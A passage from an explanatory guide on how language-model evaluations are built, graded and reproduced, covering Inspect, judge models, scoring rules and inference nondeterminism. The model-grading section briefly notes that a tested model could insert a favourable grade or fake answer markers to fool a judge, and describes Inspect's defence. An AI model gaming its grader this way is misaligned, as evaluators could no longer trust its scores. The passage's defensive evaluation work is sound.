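In Inspect, a short Python function defines the task by combining a dataset, a solver that produces an answer and a scorer that grades it. For HellaSwag, a helper function converts each row to Inspect's format and turns the stored position of the correct ending into a letter, so 1 becomes B. Inspect then shuffles the endings with a fixed random seed and updates the correct letter to match.

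The solver, `multiple_choice()`, lists the four endings with letters and calls the model. The scorer, `choice()`, compares the letter in the reply with the correct one. The pet question therefore needs only one request, and the model has to state its choice in text. This works with providers that don't return probabilities, but a model can lose marks for not following the letter format, as GPT-NeoX-20B did on ARC. Inspect can also request the probabilities of the tokens a model writes, where the provider supplies them, but `choice()` doesn't use them.

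The same structure works for agents. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model searches a computer for a hidden string. The solver is an agent loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating these steps until it submits an answer. The model's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the evaluator's computer. The scorer only checks whether the submitted answer contains the string.

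The example allows three submissions and 30 messages. These limits are part of the configuration, because a model that finds the string on its third attempt passes here but would fail with only one. To compare scaffolds on the same task, a researcher can keep the dataset and scorer and replace the built-in loop with an existing coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI.

Inspect has model-based scorers for answers that are hard to match by rule. By default, the model under test grades its own answers, as gpt-3.5-turbo apparently did in OpenAI's spider-sql run. Users can choose another grader on the command line, and anyone who publishes a score should say which model graded the answers.

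Inspect writes a log for every run, by default to a folder called "logs". The file has a header with information about the run, followed by the samples and their transcripts. Users can read it in a viewer or load it into Python, and Inspect's *Log Files* describes an API for accessing all the recorded data. The transcript also records how an agent found the string.

Inspect's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026, some of which corrected faults that could have affected results. Before version 0.3.277, simultaneous requests to different local Hugging Face models could all run with the first request's model and settings. A researcher who compared two such models in parallel might have tested one of them twice. Until version 0.3.284, a logged message could change if an agent later edited it in memory, so the log didn't always show what the model had received.

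This pace helps evaluators who need support for new models and agent products, but it makes comparisons over time harder. A team that measures one model in early October and another at the end of the month should either use the same version of Inspect for both or rerun the first model on the newer version. Writing an Inspect task also takes more programming than writing a YAML file, and authors have more settings to document because solvers are flexible.

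### Grading saved answers again

If a log contains the model's answers and the reference answers, a researcher can grade the model's answers again without rerunning it, as with the results files exported from OpenAI's platform. Suppose a model answers the pet question with "The second ending" and a simple scorer marks this wrong because it contains no letter. A corrected scorer can match the saved answer to B and mark it right.

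Inspect has a command for this, `inspect score`, which is useful when the framework's own scorers have faults. In version 0.3.277, the developers corrected two text-matching scorers that gave full marks whenever the reference answer became empty after normalisation, the step that removes unimportant differences between texts. This could happen if, for example, a reference consisted only of punctuation. Teams with older logs can look for such references and regrade the affected samples.

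Regrading old answers can't fix a faulty prompt, because it doesn't show how the model would have answered the corrected one. This limit applies to the change in Inspect version 0.3.278, which reordered text and images in some prompts, including those from `multiple_choice()`, and came with a warning that scores may shift when users rerun these tests. It also applies to EleutherAI's corrections to RACE and MMLU-Pro.

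The scores a researcher can recalculate also depend on what the framework saved. For the pet question, lm-evaluation-harness can save the four log-probabilities, which are enough to compare the plain and length-corrected accuracies but don't show which letter the model would have written. An Inspect log with only the reply "B" doesn't contain the probabilities of the other three endings. A scorer that examines sandbox files after an agent has finished needs those files, and the evaluator may have deleted the sandbox. If the new grader is a model, regrading costs money and may give slightly different marks each time.

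In lm-evaluation-harness, users can also separate the two steps from the start with the `--predict_only` option, which collects the model's outputs without scoring them. EleutherAI suggests it for tasks where grading is complicated or involves running untrusted code, so that users can grade the outputs elsewhere.

Logs from other people carry a security risk. Before October 2026, `inspect score` could import a program file listed in the log as its scorer, so a user who regraded a stranger's log could have run code chosen by the stranger if the file was on the user's computer. The developers stopped Inspect from importing such files in versions 0.3.286 and 0.3.287.

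### Inspect Evals and faults in ready-made tests

Most of the ready-made tests for Inspect are in a separate package, Inspect Evals. *Inspect Evals* (2026) still lists the UK AI Security Institute as its author, but Generality Labs, a non-profit in London, now maintains the package. The project began in 2024 with contributions from the institute, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Version 0.30.0 came out on 23 November 2026.

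The maintainers accept code changes only from contributors they have approved. Anyone else who finds a fault in a test can open an issue and upload Inspect logs that demonstrate it. The maintainers use the logs to judge how severe the fault is and what caused it. For example, if a user reports that the HellaSwag test marks right answers wrong, the log would show whether the prompt listed the endings correctly, whether the model chose the right one and whether the scorer misread its reply. Without the log, the maintainers would have to rerun the test and hope the problem recurred.

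This procedure works best for faults that are visible in a transcript. Users who look only at the final percentage have no reason to report anything, and users may complain less about a grader that accepts wrong answers than about one that rejects right ones. Uploaded logs are not a random sample of runs, so they can show that a fault exists but not how often it occurs.

Test writers can keep a new test in their own repository and list it in the project's register, so the maintainers don't have to take over every contribution. But the quality and upkeep of each listed test then depend on its author.

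The Inspect framework and the Inspect Evals tests have separate version numbers. Inspect Evals 0.30.0 requires Inspect 0.3.285 or later, so two researchers can run the same version of the tests on different versions of the framework. A paper needs to report both version numbers to identify a test.

### The four frameworks compared

| | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect | OpenAI Evals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
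| Token probabilities | Standard for multiple choice, if the backend supplies them | Needed for the "separate" method | Optional, and unused by the standard multiple-choice scorer | Not available, since the interface returns only text |
| Agent tasks | No request type for tools or repeated turns | No agent among its three main objects | Built-in agents, tools and sandboxes | Possible inside a completion function, but the grader gets only the final text |
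| Versioning | A number in each task file, plus the package version | Package version and saved run specification | Separate versions for Inspect and Inspect Evals | A version in the eval's name |
| What it logs | Settings, seeds and software details; individual outputs on request | Run specification, prompts, responses and statistics | Run information, samples and transcripts | Run specification, answers, grader's replies and marks |
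| Maintainer | EleutherAI, with outside contributors | Volunteers; in maintenance mode since June 2026 | UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs; Generality Labs for Inspect Evals | OpenAI, with few signs of active development |

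## How an answer becomes a score

The simplest graders compare the model's text with a reference answer by a fixed rule. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the largest planet in the solar system and offers (A) Neptune, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn and (D) Mars. The reference is "B", and the model writes "The answer is Jupiter (B)". Some common rules mark this right and others mark it wrong.

### Matching text

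OpenAI Evals has three basic rules:

- Match accepts an answer that begins with the reference.
- Includes accepts an answer that contains the reference anywhere.
- FuzzyMatch accepts an answer that contains the reference, or one that the reference contains.

If a sample lists several references, the answer only has to pass with one of them.

Fuzzy rules often clean up both texts first. The Python package llmp, for example, converts them to lower case and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". A grader can instead extract the answer with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a piece of text. For example, the pattern `\(([A-D])\)` finds a capital letter from A to D in round brackets, and the grader compares that letter with the reference.

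| Answer (reference "B") | Match | Includes | llmp's fuzzy rule | Letter in brackets | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is Jupiter (B) | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| B | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Because of its size, Saturn (C) | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Probably Saturn (C) | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Every rule misgrades at least one answer. "Because" begins with a B, so Match and Includes accept an answer that names Saturn. The fuzzy rule ignores case, so it also accepts "Probably", which contains a "b". The bracket pattern avoids both errors but rejects a "B" without brackets.

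The one-letter reference causes much of the trouble. With "Jupiter" as the reference, Includes would accept the first answer and reject the other three, and only the rejection of the plain "B" would be a mistake. A fuzzy rule can still fail with a longer reference. It also accepts any answer contained in the reference, so "9" passes when the reference is "1989". The clean-up can cause errors too. If the right option is A, llmp's code deletes the reference as if it were an article, and then accepts only answers that are also empty after cleaning. A plain "A" therefore passes, but "The answer is Neptune (A)" fails.

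Rules with similar names can differ between frameworks. According to UK AISI's *Scorers*, Inspect's `match()` looks for the reference at the end of the answer by default, whereas OpenAI's Match looks at the beginning. Inspect's `includes()` ignores case by default, so it would accept "Probably Saturn (C)", which OpenAI's Includes rejects. If a paper reports only "string matching", readers can't tell which of these rules it used.

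Many prompts tell the model to end with a fixed phrase such as "ANSWER: B", which makes the answer easier to extract. When Inspect's extraction rules find no answer in the required form, they mark the sample wrong and record the format as the reason. An evaluator can then separate format failures, like those of GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC, from wrong answers.

Some answers call for more specialised rules. Inspect can compare numbers after removing currency symbols and thousands separators, or test whether two formulas are mathematically equivalent. For short free text it also has the F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words. If $p$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and $r$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

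$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

Against the reference "carbon dioxide", the answer "carbon dioxide gas" has $p=2/3$ and $r=1$, so it scores 0.8. "Carbon monoxide" is a different gas but still scores 0.5 because it shares the word "carbon", so a partial score doesn't always indicate partial knowledge.

### Scoring by probability

Log-likelihood scoring needs no extraction, because the model doesn't write anything. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1,\ldots,a_m$, the score is

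$$\ell(a \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}).$$

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, but it avoids the extremely small numbers that long answers would produce.

The sum tends to favour short answers, because a further token can never raise it. Many frameworks therefore also report a version that corrects for length, and the correction can reverse the choice. Suppose the planet question offers the full texts "Jupiter" and "the planet Saturn", with these invented values:

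| Answer | Log-probability of each token | Sum | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| the planet Saturn | −0.9, −0.1, −1.1 | −2.1 | −0.7 |

The sum is higher for "Jupiter", which has a probability of about 30%, than for "the planet Saturn", which has 12%. The mean is higher for "the planet Saturn". In an answer to this question, "planet" is easy to predict after "the", so it raises the mean even though it doesn't help identify the largest planet.

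Dividing by the number of characters gives about −0.17 for "Jupiter" and −0.12 for "the planet Saturn", so "the planet Saturn" again scores higher. This correction has the advantage of not depending on how a particular model splits text into tokens. Another method takes the answer's log-probability after the question and subtracts its log-probability after a neutral prompt, to measure how much the question makes the answer more likely. None of these corrections is right for every test. An evaluator who tries them all and reports the best result inflates the score, so the evaluator has to choose one before seeing the results. If each answer is a single letter that takes up one token, the sum and the mean are the same, and no length correction is needed.

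Inspect has a related scorer, `target_perplexity()`, that uses only the reference answer. Perplexity per token is $e$ raised to the negative mean log-probability, so it would be 3.3 for "Jupiter" and 2.0 for "the planet Saturn". A lower value means the text is easier for the model to predict. But a low perplexity for the right answer doesn't show that the model ranks it above wrong answers, because a wrong answer could have a lower one.

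### Choosing an answer and producing one

Log-likelihood scoring measures which of the listed answers a model prefers, while free-form scoring measures whether it can produce an acceptable answer. A model could assign 2% to "Jupiter", less than 1% to each of the other options and 40% to "the Sun", which isn't on the list. Log-likelihood scoring would mark this as correct, but if asked the question without the options, the model would probably answer "the Sun" and be wrong. A model can also be right under free-form scoring and wrong under log-likelihood scoring, when it writes "It's Jupiter" but gives a low probability to the exact wording in the dataset.

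Log-likelihood scoring is the better choice for small or partly trained models and for base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. It needs no sampling, so random draws can't change the result. It can also show progress that free-form scoring misses. For example, further training might raise the right answer's log-probability from −5 to −2 while another answer still ranks first, so accuracy stays the same.

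Free-form scoring is better suited to models that people use in conversation and to tasks such as writing code, where nobody can list every acceptable answer. It also lets a model reason before it answers.

With many hosted models, evaluators have to score the text that the model wrote, because the API returns nothing else. Other APIs also return probabilities for that text and for a few alternatives at each position, but log-likelihood scoring needs the probability of text that the evaluator supplied. For example, "Jupiter" might appear among the alternatives for the first token, but the API wouldn't show how probable "planet Saturn" would have been after "the".

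### Grading with a model

Some answers vary too much to score with string-matching rules and are too open-ended for multiple choice. In these cases, an evaluator can have another model, often called a judge, score the answer against a rubric that describes what a good answer must do.

UK AISI's *Model Grading* gives an example for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The judge receives the user's message and the reply, with no reference answer, and marks the reply correct if it pushes back on a false belief and incorrect if it reinforces the belief. A reply that changes the subject does neither, and two judges could reasonably mark it differently, so a good rubric has to settle such cases in advance.

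By default, Inspect asks the judge to reason first, then grade the answer correct or incorrect. The framework reads the last grade in the judge's output, because an earlier one could be part of the reasoning or quoted from the answer. A tested model could also write a favourable grade into its answer, or imitate the marker that shows where the answer ends. To prevent this, Inspect adds a random code to the markers for each grading request and tells the judge to distrust markers that lack it. Exact repetition is then harder, because the judge never receives the same prompt twice.

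UK AISI also warns that judges usually run with the provider's default settings, often with a temperature above zero, so borderline grades can change between runs. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. Some judges can't be set to zero. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reasons by default, and Inspect drops the temperature setting while an OpenAI model is reasoning.

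A score from a panel of judges depends less on any one model. Inspect assigns a grade only if more than half of the panel returns it. If one of three judges gives an unreadable verdict and the other two disagree, the sample stays unscored.

Unscored samples drop out of the average. If a judge accepts 70 of 100 answers, rejects 20 and gives no readable verdict on 10, the score is 70 out of 90, or 78%. Leaving out the ten is reasonable because the judge failed, not the tested model. But these might be the hardest answers to grade, so a report should include the number left out.

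### What a change of judge does

OpenAI recommends checking a model grader against human evaluation before running a test at scale, because every such grader has an error rate. Errors of different kinds affect the score differently. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are really correct, $a$ the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and $b$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The expected score is

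$$E[s] = \pi a + (1-\pi)b.$$

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct. A strict judge with $a=0.95$ and $b=0.05$ gives an expected score of 59%. A lenient judge with $a=0.98$ and $b=0.30$ gives 71%. Replacing the strict judge with the lenient one raises the expected score by 12 points even though the model hasn't changed.

The lenient judge also narrows the gap between models' scores. If a second model answers 70% correctly, it scores 9 points higher than the first under the strict judge and only about 7 points higher under the lenient one. The order stays the same because each judge makes errors at the same rates for both models. But if a judge accepts 30% of one model's wrong answers and only 5% of another's, perhaps because the first writes more confidently, their scores can differ by 10 points even if they are equally accurate.

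### Comparing two answers

In many judged tests, the judge picks the better of two answers. This suits open-ended requests, such as writing a letter, where a judge may find it easier to compare answers than to score each one on its own. AlpacaEval, for example, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model and reports how often the tested model wins.

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, introduced a framework that runs AlpacaEval and several similar benchmarks with exchangeable judges. By default, the judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the framework converts the two scores into a probability that answer B is better:

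$$P(B \text{ is better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3(s_B-s_A)}}.$$

Scores of 10 and 1 give 94%, while scores of 10 and 9 give 57%. A narrow preference therefore counts for less than a clear one, whereas a simple vote would count both equally.

The judge has to read one answer first, and its verdict can depend on the order. If it gives 8 to whichever answer comes first and 7 to the other, the first answer always gets 57%. If the tested model's answer always comes first, this small bias helps it on every question. JudgeArena can run each comparison in both orders, which in this example gives the tested model an average of 50%.

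Swapping the order of the answers doubles the number of judgements, and it doesn't show which answer is better if the judge responds only to position. A 50% win rate could mean that two models are equally good or that the judge reversed its verdict on every pair, so the share of reversed verdicts is also worth reporting. Lushtaku and colleagues used a single fixed order in their own comparison of eight models. If every model took the same position against the baseline, a position bias would have moved all the win rates in the same direction, distorting the rates more than the ranking.

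Judges have other known biases, including preferences for long answers and for their own writing. Swapping the order does nothing about either.

### Agreement with human votes

Raw agreement with human labels, the figure that a meta-eval reports, can look better than it is, because two people who flip coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

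$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When two verdicts are equally common, 60% agreement gives a kappa of 0.2.

Lushtaku and colleagues tested judges on English-language votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They also measured how closely each judge's ranking of 20 models matched the human ranking, using Spearman correlation, where 1 means the same order. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

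| Judge | Cost per 1,000 judgements | Rank correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.25 | 0.72 (0.36–0.91) | 0.17 (0.14–0.20) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | $0.47 | 0.73 (0.37–0.91) | 0.17 (0.13–0.20) |
| Qwen3.5 122B | $4.16 | 0.69 (0.29–0.92) | 0.15 (0.12–0.18) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | $0.43 | 0.75 (0.41–0.93) | 0.12 (0.09–0.15) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.36 | 0.75 (0.39–0.91) | 0.11 (0.08–0.14) |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | $0.74 | 0.48 (0.03–0.80) | 0.08 (0.05–0.11) |

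These kappas are low. If the verdicts were equally common, 0.17 would mean agreement on about 58% of pairs. But people also disagree about which of two chatbot answers they prefer. When the researchers judged 200 examples in French and English themselves, they reached a kappa of only 0.2. They say the models did better than this, although the highest English value they report is 0.17. The results show that a judge predicts individual votes poorly, but much of the disagreement may come from the votes themselves. The results don't give an error rate for questions with a definite answer.

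Over many comparisons, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Lushtaku and colleagues used Gemma's verdicts to estimate Elo ratings, which rate models by how often they beat each other. The estimates differed from the human-based ratings by 54 points on average. An error of that size would make one of two equal models appear to beat the other 58% of the time. The estimates are accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank close competitors.

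The table also shows that rank correlation is a poor basis for choosing a judge. Qwen3.5 9B has a higher correlation than the much larger Qwen3.5 122B but a lower kappa, and with only 20 models, the intervals for the correlation are too wide to distinguish the two judges.

Judges' agreement with people also varies by language. In three languages, the researchers couldn't rule out that this agreement was due to chance, and JudgeArena excludes such languages by default. A judge validated on English conversations needs a new check before it grades Ukrainian conversations or SQL.

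There is less direct evidence on how much published scores move when only the judge changes. Lushtaku and colleagues cite earlier multilingual work in which the results differed notably between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their own comparison of eight models used Gemma as the only judge, so it can't show how the win rates would have changed with another. When they translated the judge's prompt into Arabic, Polish, Ukrainian and Chinese to match the questions, no win rate moved by more than about two percentage points, but a different judge model could make a much larger difference.

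### Repeating a judged run

A judged score depends on two models and two sets of prompts, so repeating it takes a longer record than a string rule does. For every run, JudgeArena stores:

- the exact command and all the settings, including defaults that the user didn't type
- the Git identifier of the code and the versions of the software it depends on
- hashes of the judge's prompts, which are short fingerprints that change if the text changes
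- a hash of the question numbers, to show whether two runs covered the same questions
- the number of wins, losses, ties and missing verdicts, with each judgement in a separate file
- any answers or prompts that the software cut off at a length limit.

In an example with 30 comparisons, the tested model had 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties and 2 missing verdicts. The framework reported a win rate of 0.143, which matches a calculation that counts each tie as half a win and leaves out the missing verdicts. Counting the missing verdicts as losses would have given 0.133.

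Knowing which answers reached the length limit can also change how a reader interprets a result. In the comparison of eight models, 24.1% of EuroLLM-1.7B's answers reached the limit. Its low win rates may therefore be partly due to a small token limit, although many of those answers seemed to be of little value anyway.

This information is enough to reconstruct an evaluation's set-up but not necessarily its verdicts, although Lushtaku and colleagues say it is enough to reconstruct any evaluation. They acknowledge elsewhere that calculations on graphics processors can vary and that companies can change hosted models. Researchers also couldn't tell from the hash of question numbers alone whether someone had edited a question and kept its number. They can at least keep a copy of a judge with open weights. m-Arena-Hard, a multilingual benchmark, originally used GPT-4o as its judge, and OpenAI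 is retiring that model.

Even if a JudgeArena run is repeated exactly, its results aren't comparable with the benchmarks' own leaderboards, because JudgeArena keeps the original questions but replaces the grading method. AlpacaEval's original judge, a GPT-4 model from 2023, picks one of two answers with a single token, and the benchmark then corrects the win rate for answer length. In the first version of Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the judge writes its own answer before giving one of five verdicts. MT-Bench, a test with 80 conversations, normally has the judge score each answer separately from 1 to 10. JudgeArena's published runs replace all three methods with a pair of scores from 0 to 10. A model with a 54% win rate in JudgeArena could therefore have a quite different result on the official leaderboard, even if both numbers are correct.

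### Repeatable and wrong

A grader can make the same mistake every time. OpenAI's Match will always accept "Because of its size, Saturn (C)" when the reference is "B", because the answer starts with that letter. A model judge at temperature zero can prefer the longer answer just as consistently. Running the test ten times and comparing the marks shows where verdicts vary, but it can't detect an error the grader makes on every run.

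The remedy is to have people mark a random sample of the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. If they disagree with the grader on 8 of 100 answers, the estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. The sample has to include answers the grader accepted, which the review of failures in spider-sql left out.

It is often better to sample accepted and rejected answers separately. Suppose a grader accepts 800 of 1,000 answers. People check 100 of the accepted ones and find 5 wrong, then check 100 of the rejected ones and find 20 right. The estimated true score is

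$$\frac{800 \times 0.95 + 200 \times 0.20}{1000} = 0.80.$$

This equals the grader's own score, although about 80 of its 1,000 marks are wrong, because the 40 answers it wrongly accepted cancel the 40 it wrongly rejected. If only 2 of the 100 rejected answers had been right, the grader would have made fewer mistakes, about 44, but the true score would be 76% and the reported 80% would be too high. A grader's error rate therefore doesn't show how much its errors change the score. To estimate that, an evaluator needs to check both accepted and rejected answers.

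The human marks can also be wrong. Having two people mark some of the same answers shows how often they disagree, and discussing those cases often exposes a gap in the rubric. Evaluators who compare two models should check the grader on answers from both, because it may be accurate on one model's short, plain answers but less accurate on the other's long ones.

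## What must be recorded and fixed to repeat a run

Even with a perfect grader, a run isn't repeatable if the model's answers change. Several pieces of software use the stored weights to produce text, and any of them can change an answer even when the model, the question and the grader stay the same.

### From stored weights to printed text

Suppose a framework asks a chat model "What is 7 × 8?". The question goes through these steps:

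1. The chat template puts the question into the layout the model learned in training, with markers for each speaker's turn and often a system message. Two versions of a template may differ by a single marker or line break.
2. The tokeniser cuts the resulting string into tokens and replaces each with a number. An extra space can produce a different token, and two implementations of one tokeniser may cut some strings differently.
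3. The inference engine loads the weights at a certain numerical precision. The original file might use 16 bits for each weight, but some engines load a version rounded to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory.
4. The engine computes the logits, usually in a batch with other requests. The batch size and the type of graphics processor (GPU) can affect how it rounds.
5. The sampler picks a token. Besides the temperature, it may use a limit on how many candidates it considers, a penalty for repeating earlier tokens, and a seed for the random draws.
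6. Generation ends at an end marker, a stop sequence or the token limit, and software may then trim the text.
7. If a company hosts the model, it controls most of these steps, and its server can also return an error or half an answer.

A seed fixes only the random numbers. Suppose the sampler draws 0.67 and picks the first token if its probability is above that number. The model writes the first token if its probability is 0.6701, but another token if it is 0.6699. A tiny change in step 4 can therefore change the answer even with the same seed.

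### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

At temperature 0 the sampler draws no random numbers, so identical logits always give identical text. But the logits may not be identical, because computers round after each addition and the result depends on the order. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 is 8. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore has no effect:

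$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0,$$
$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1.$$

A model's logits come from sums of thousands of products. Kernels, the small programs that do this arithmetic on a GPU, normally add the numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that it is therefore mostly wrong to blame changing output on the GPU's parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a popular explanation. When the AI company repeated one matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit.

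The order of addition changes when the batch size changes. With many requests in a batch, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. With only a few, some cores would be idle, so the kernel divides one sum among several cores and combines their partial results. For example, the exact sum of 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1 is 2. One core adding them from left to right in single precision gets 1. If one core adds the first two numbers and another adds the last two, they get 100,000,000 and −100,000,000, and the total is 0.

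On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests. The server would give the same output if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no user can arrange that. Thinking Machines Lab reports that output also varies on a researcher's own hardware with the vLLM or SGLang engines.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one occurred 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

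The remedy was to rewrite the kernels so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This was needed for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens). Attention was the hardest. Depending on the server's load, an engine might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 or two groups of 500. The new kernel always uses the same group size, such as 256, which divides the tokens into groups of 256, 256, 256 and 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

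The fixed order makes inference slower. In a test with a smaller model and 1,000 requests, vLLM took 26 seconds with its ordinary settings and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that SGLang's developers added, based on the same work. With either system, evaluators still need to record the hardware and software, because a different GPU or software version may round differently.

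The Feynman experiment used one prompt and counted different texts rather than different scores. A grader would accept both continuations, because Queens is in New York City. Rounding can change which token is chosen when the two most probable tokens are almost tied, and longer answers contain more of these near-ties. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a one-letter answer would almost never change, but about 10% of 1,000-token answers and 63% of 10,000-token answers would contain a change. Reasoning models write long texts before they answer, so rounding affects them more than models that answer a multiple-choice question with one letter.

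### The same weights in five software frameworks

Researchers often choose an inference engine for its speed or convenience and don't name it in the paper. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, tested whether that choice affects scores. In this August 2026 study, they ran three small chat models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each, on one consumer GPU. The software was:

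- Hugging Face's Transformers library, called directly, which served as the baseline
- the same library through its simpler "pipeline" interface
- LangChain, a toolkit that adds another layer around the pipeline
- vLLM
- Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

The models answered questions from six benchmarks. Four cover factual knowledge: MMLU, TriviaQA and two versions of TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The other two, BBQ and StereoSet, test for social bias. The researchers ran every benchmark in four generation modes, ranging from fully matched settings to each framework's defaults. The last column shows the number of statistically significant differences from the baseline across four frameworks, three models and 11 measures.

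| Mode | Settings | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Temperature 0, up to 256 new tokens | 46 of 132 |
| Fix | Temperature 0.7, with the other sampling settings matched | 53 of 132 |
| Token=256 | Each framework's defaults, except for a limit of 256 new tokens | 74 of 132 |
| Default | Each framework's defaults | 86 of 132 |

Scores differed even at temperature 0. The next table gives the average size of these differences across 14 measures, in percentage points.

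| Model | Pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

LangChain runs the same weights on the same engine as the baseline, so Masoudian and colleagues attribute the differences in its scores to how it handles the prompt. Ollama uses its own tokeniser software and a converted copy of the weights, and the experiment can't separate their effects. vLLM noticeably changed only Qwen's scores, and they attribute that change to vLLM's different kernels.

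The repetition penalty is another possible explanation for the vLLM result. This setting makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, which can change the output even at temperature 0. According to the paper, Transformers by default applies a penalty of 1.1 to Qwen and none to Llama or Gemma, while vLLM applies none to any of them. The description of the deterministic mode doesn't include the penalty. If the researchers left it at its default, Qwen was the only model whose settings differed between Transformers and vLLM, and also the only one whose scores changed. In the "Fix" mode, where every framework used 1.1, Qwen's average difference on factual benchmarks fell from 1.7 points to 0.7. But that average covers all the frameworks, and "Fix" also adds random sampling, so the drop doesn't establish that the penalty caused the vLLM result. A rerun at temperature 0 with the same penalty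 in both frameworks would show whether it did.

Masoudian and colleagues attribute about 39% of the variance between frameworks under default settings to the framework alone, and the rest to sampling and different defaults. They warn that these shares are approximate. If the repetition penalty did differ, some of the 39% also comes from a setting that users can match. The paper is also unclear about precision, describing the weights as fp16 in one place and as bfloat16, a different 16-bit format, in another.

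By default, vLLM stops after 16 new tokens, Transformers stops after 20, and Ollama continues until the model finishes. A model that writes a sentence of explanation before its answer may therefore get no marks in vLLM and full marks in Ollama.

Individual answers changed more often than the scores indicate, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With Llama, more than 5% of MMLU questions were marked differently from the baseline in 14 of the 16 combinations of framework and mode. In the worst case on StereoSet, 48% of Llama's answers differed. A researcher who tests a model on one engine before an internal intervention and on another engine afterwards could mistake such changes for effects of the intervention.

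These results are for small models and mostly short answers in English. Masoudian and colleagues cite Pape and colleagues, who found similar dependence on the engine in larger models, but didn't test larger models themselves. They recommend that every paper report the engine, its version and all the generation settings, and that comparisons between engines use temperature 0.

### The same model from different providers

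Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and their customers don't choose the engine that runs the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares several such models across API providers on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with scores averaged over four runs. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through Together and Fireworks but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which reads the values from Epoch AI's chart of 15 providers.

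The gap between providers can come from failed requests rather than from differences in what their models know. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question as wrong. If a model would answer 80% of questions correctly but requests for half of them fail even after the retries, its score is 40%. Epoch AI chose this rule to test the providers. It doesn't normally use the rule for its published scores, where it makes sure that almost no errors remain.

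The faults came in several forms:

- Some providers rejected requests because too many arrived at once.
- AtlasCloud, Mancer and others returned empty or incomplete answers although the model hadn't reached the token limit.
- SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut answers off at a lower limit than the one they advertised.
- Some requests took longer than ten minutes and timed out.
- Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the correct reasoning setting for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, so low, medium and high effort gave the same performance.

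The last fault arose on the route through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Fireworks was among the best providers for GLM-4.6 when Epoch AI used its API directly, but it returned errors and incomplete answers through OpenRouter. An evaluator therefore has to record both the provider and any service in between.

Even the choice of interface to a model can change its score. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one modelled on OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI.

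Providers served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than Qwen3, an older model. Developers often fix such bugs in the weeks after a release, which is when independent evaluators most want to publish a score. The chart of providers therefore covers only one period, and a provider that did badly then may work well now. Epoch AI suggests using the developer's own API as a reference, but that API may offer weaker data protection, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the test questions private.

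### Old records and new runs

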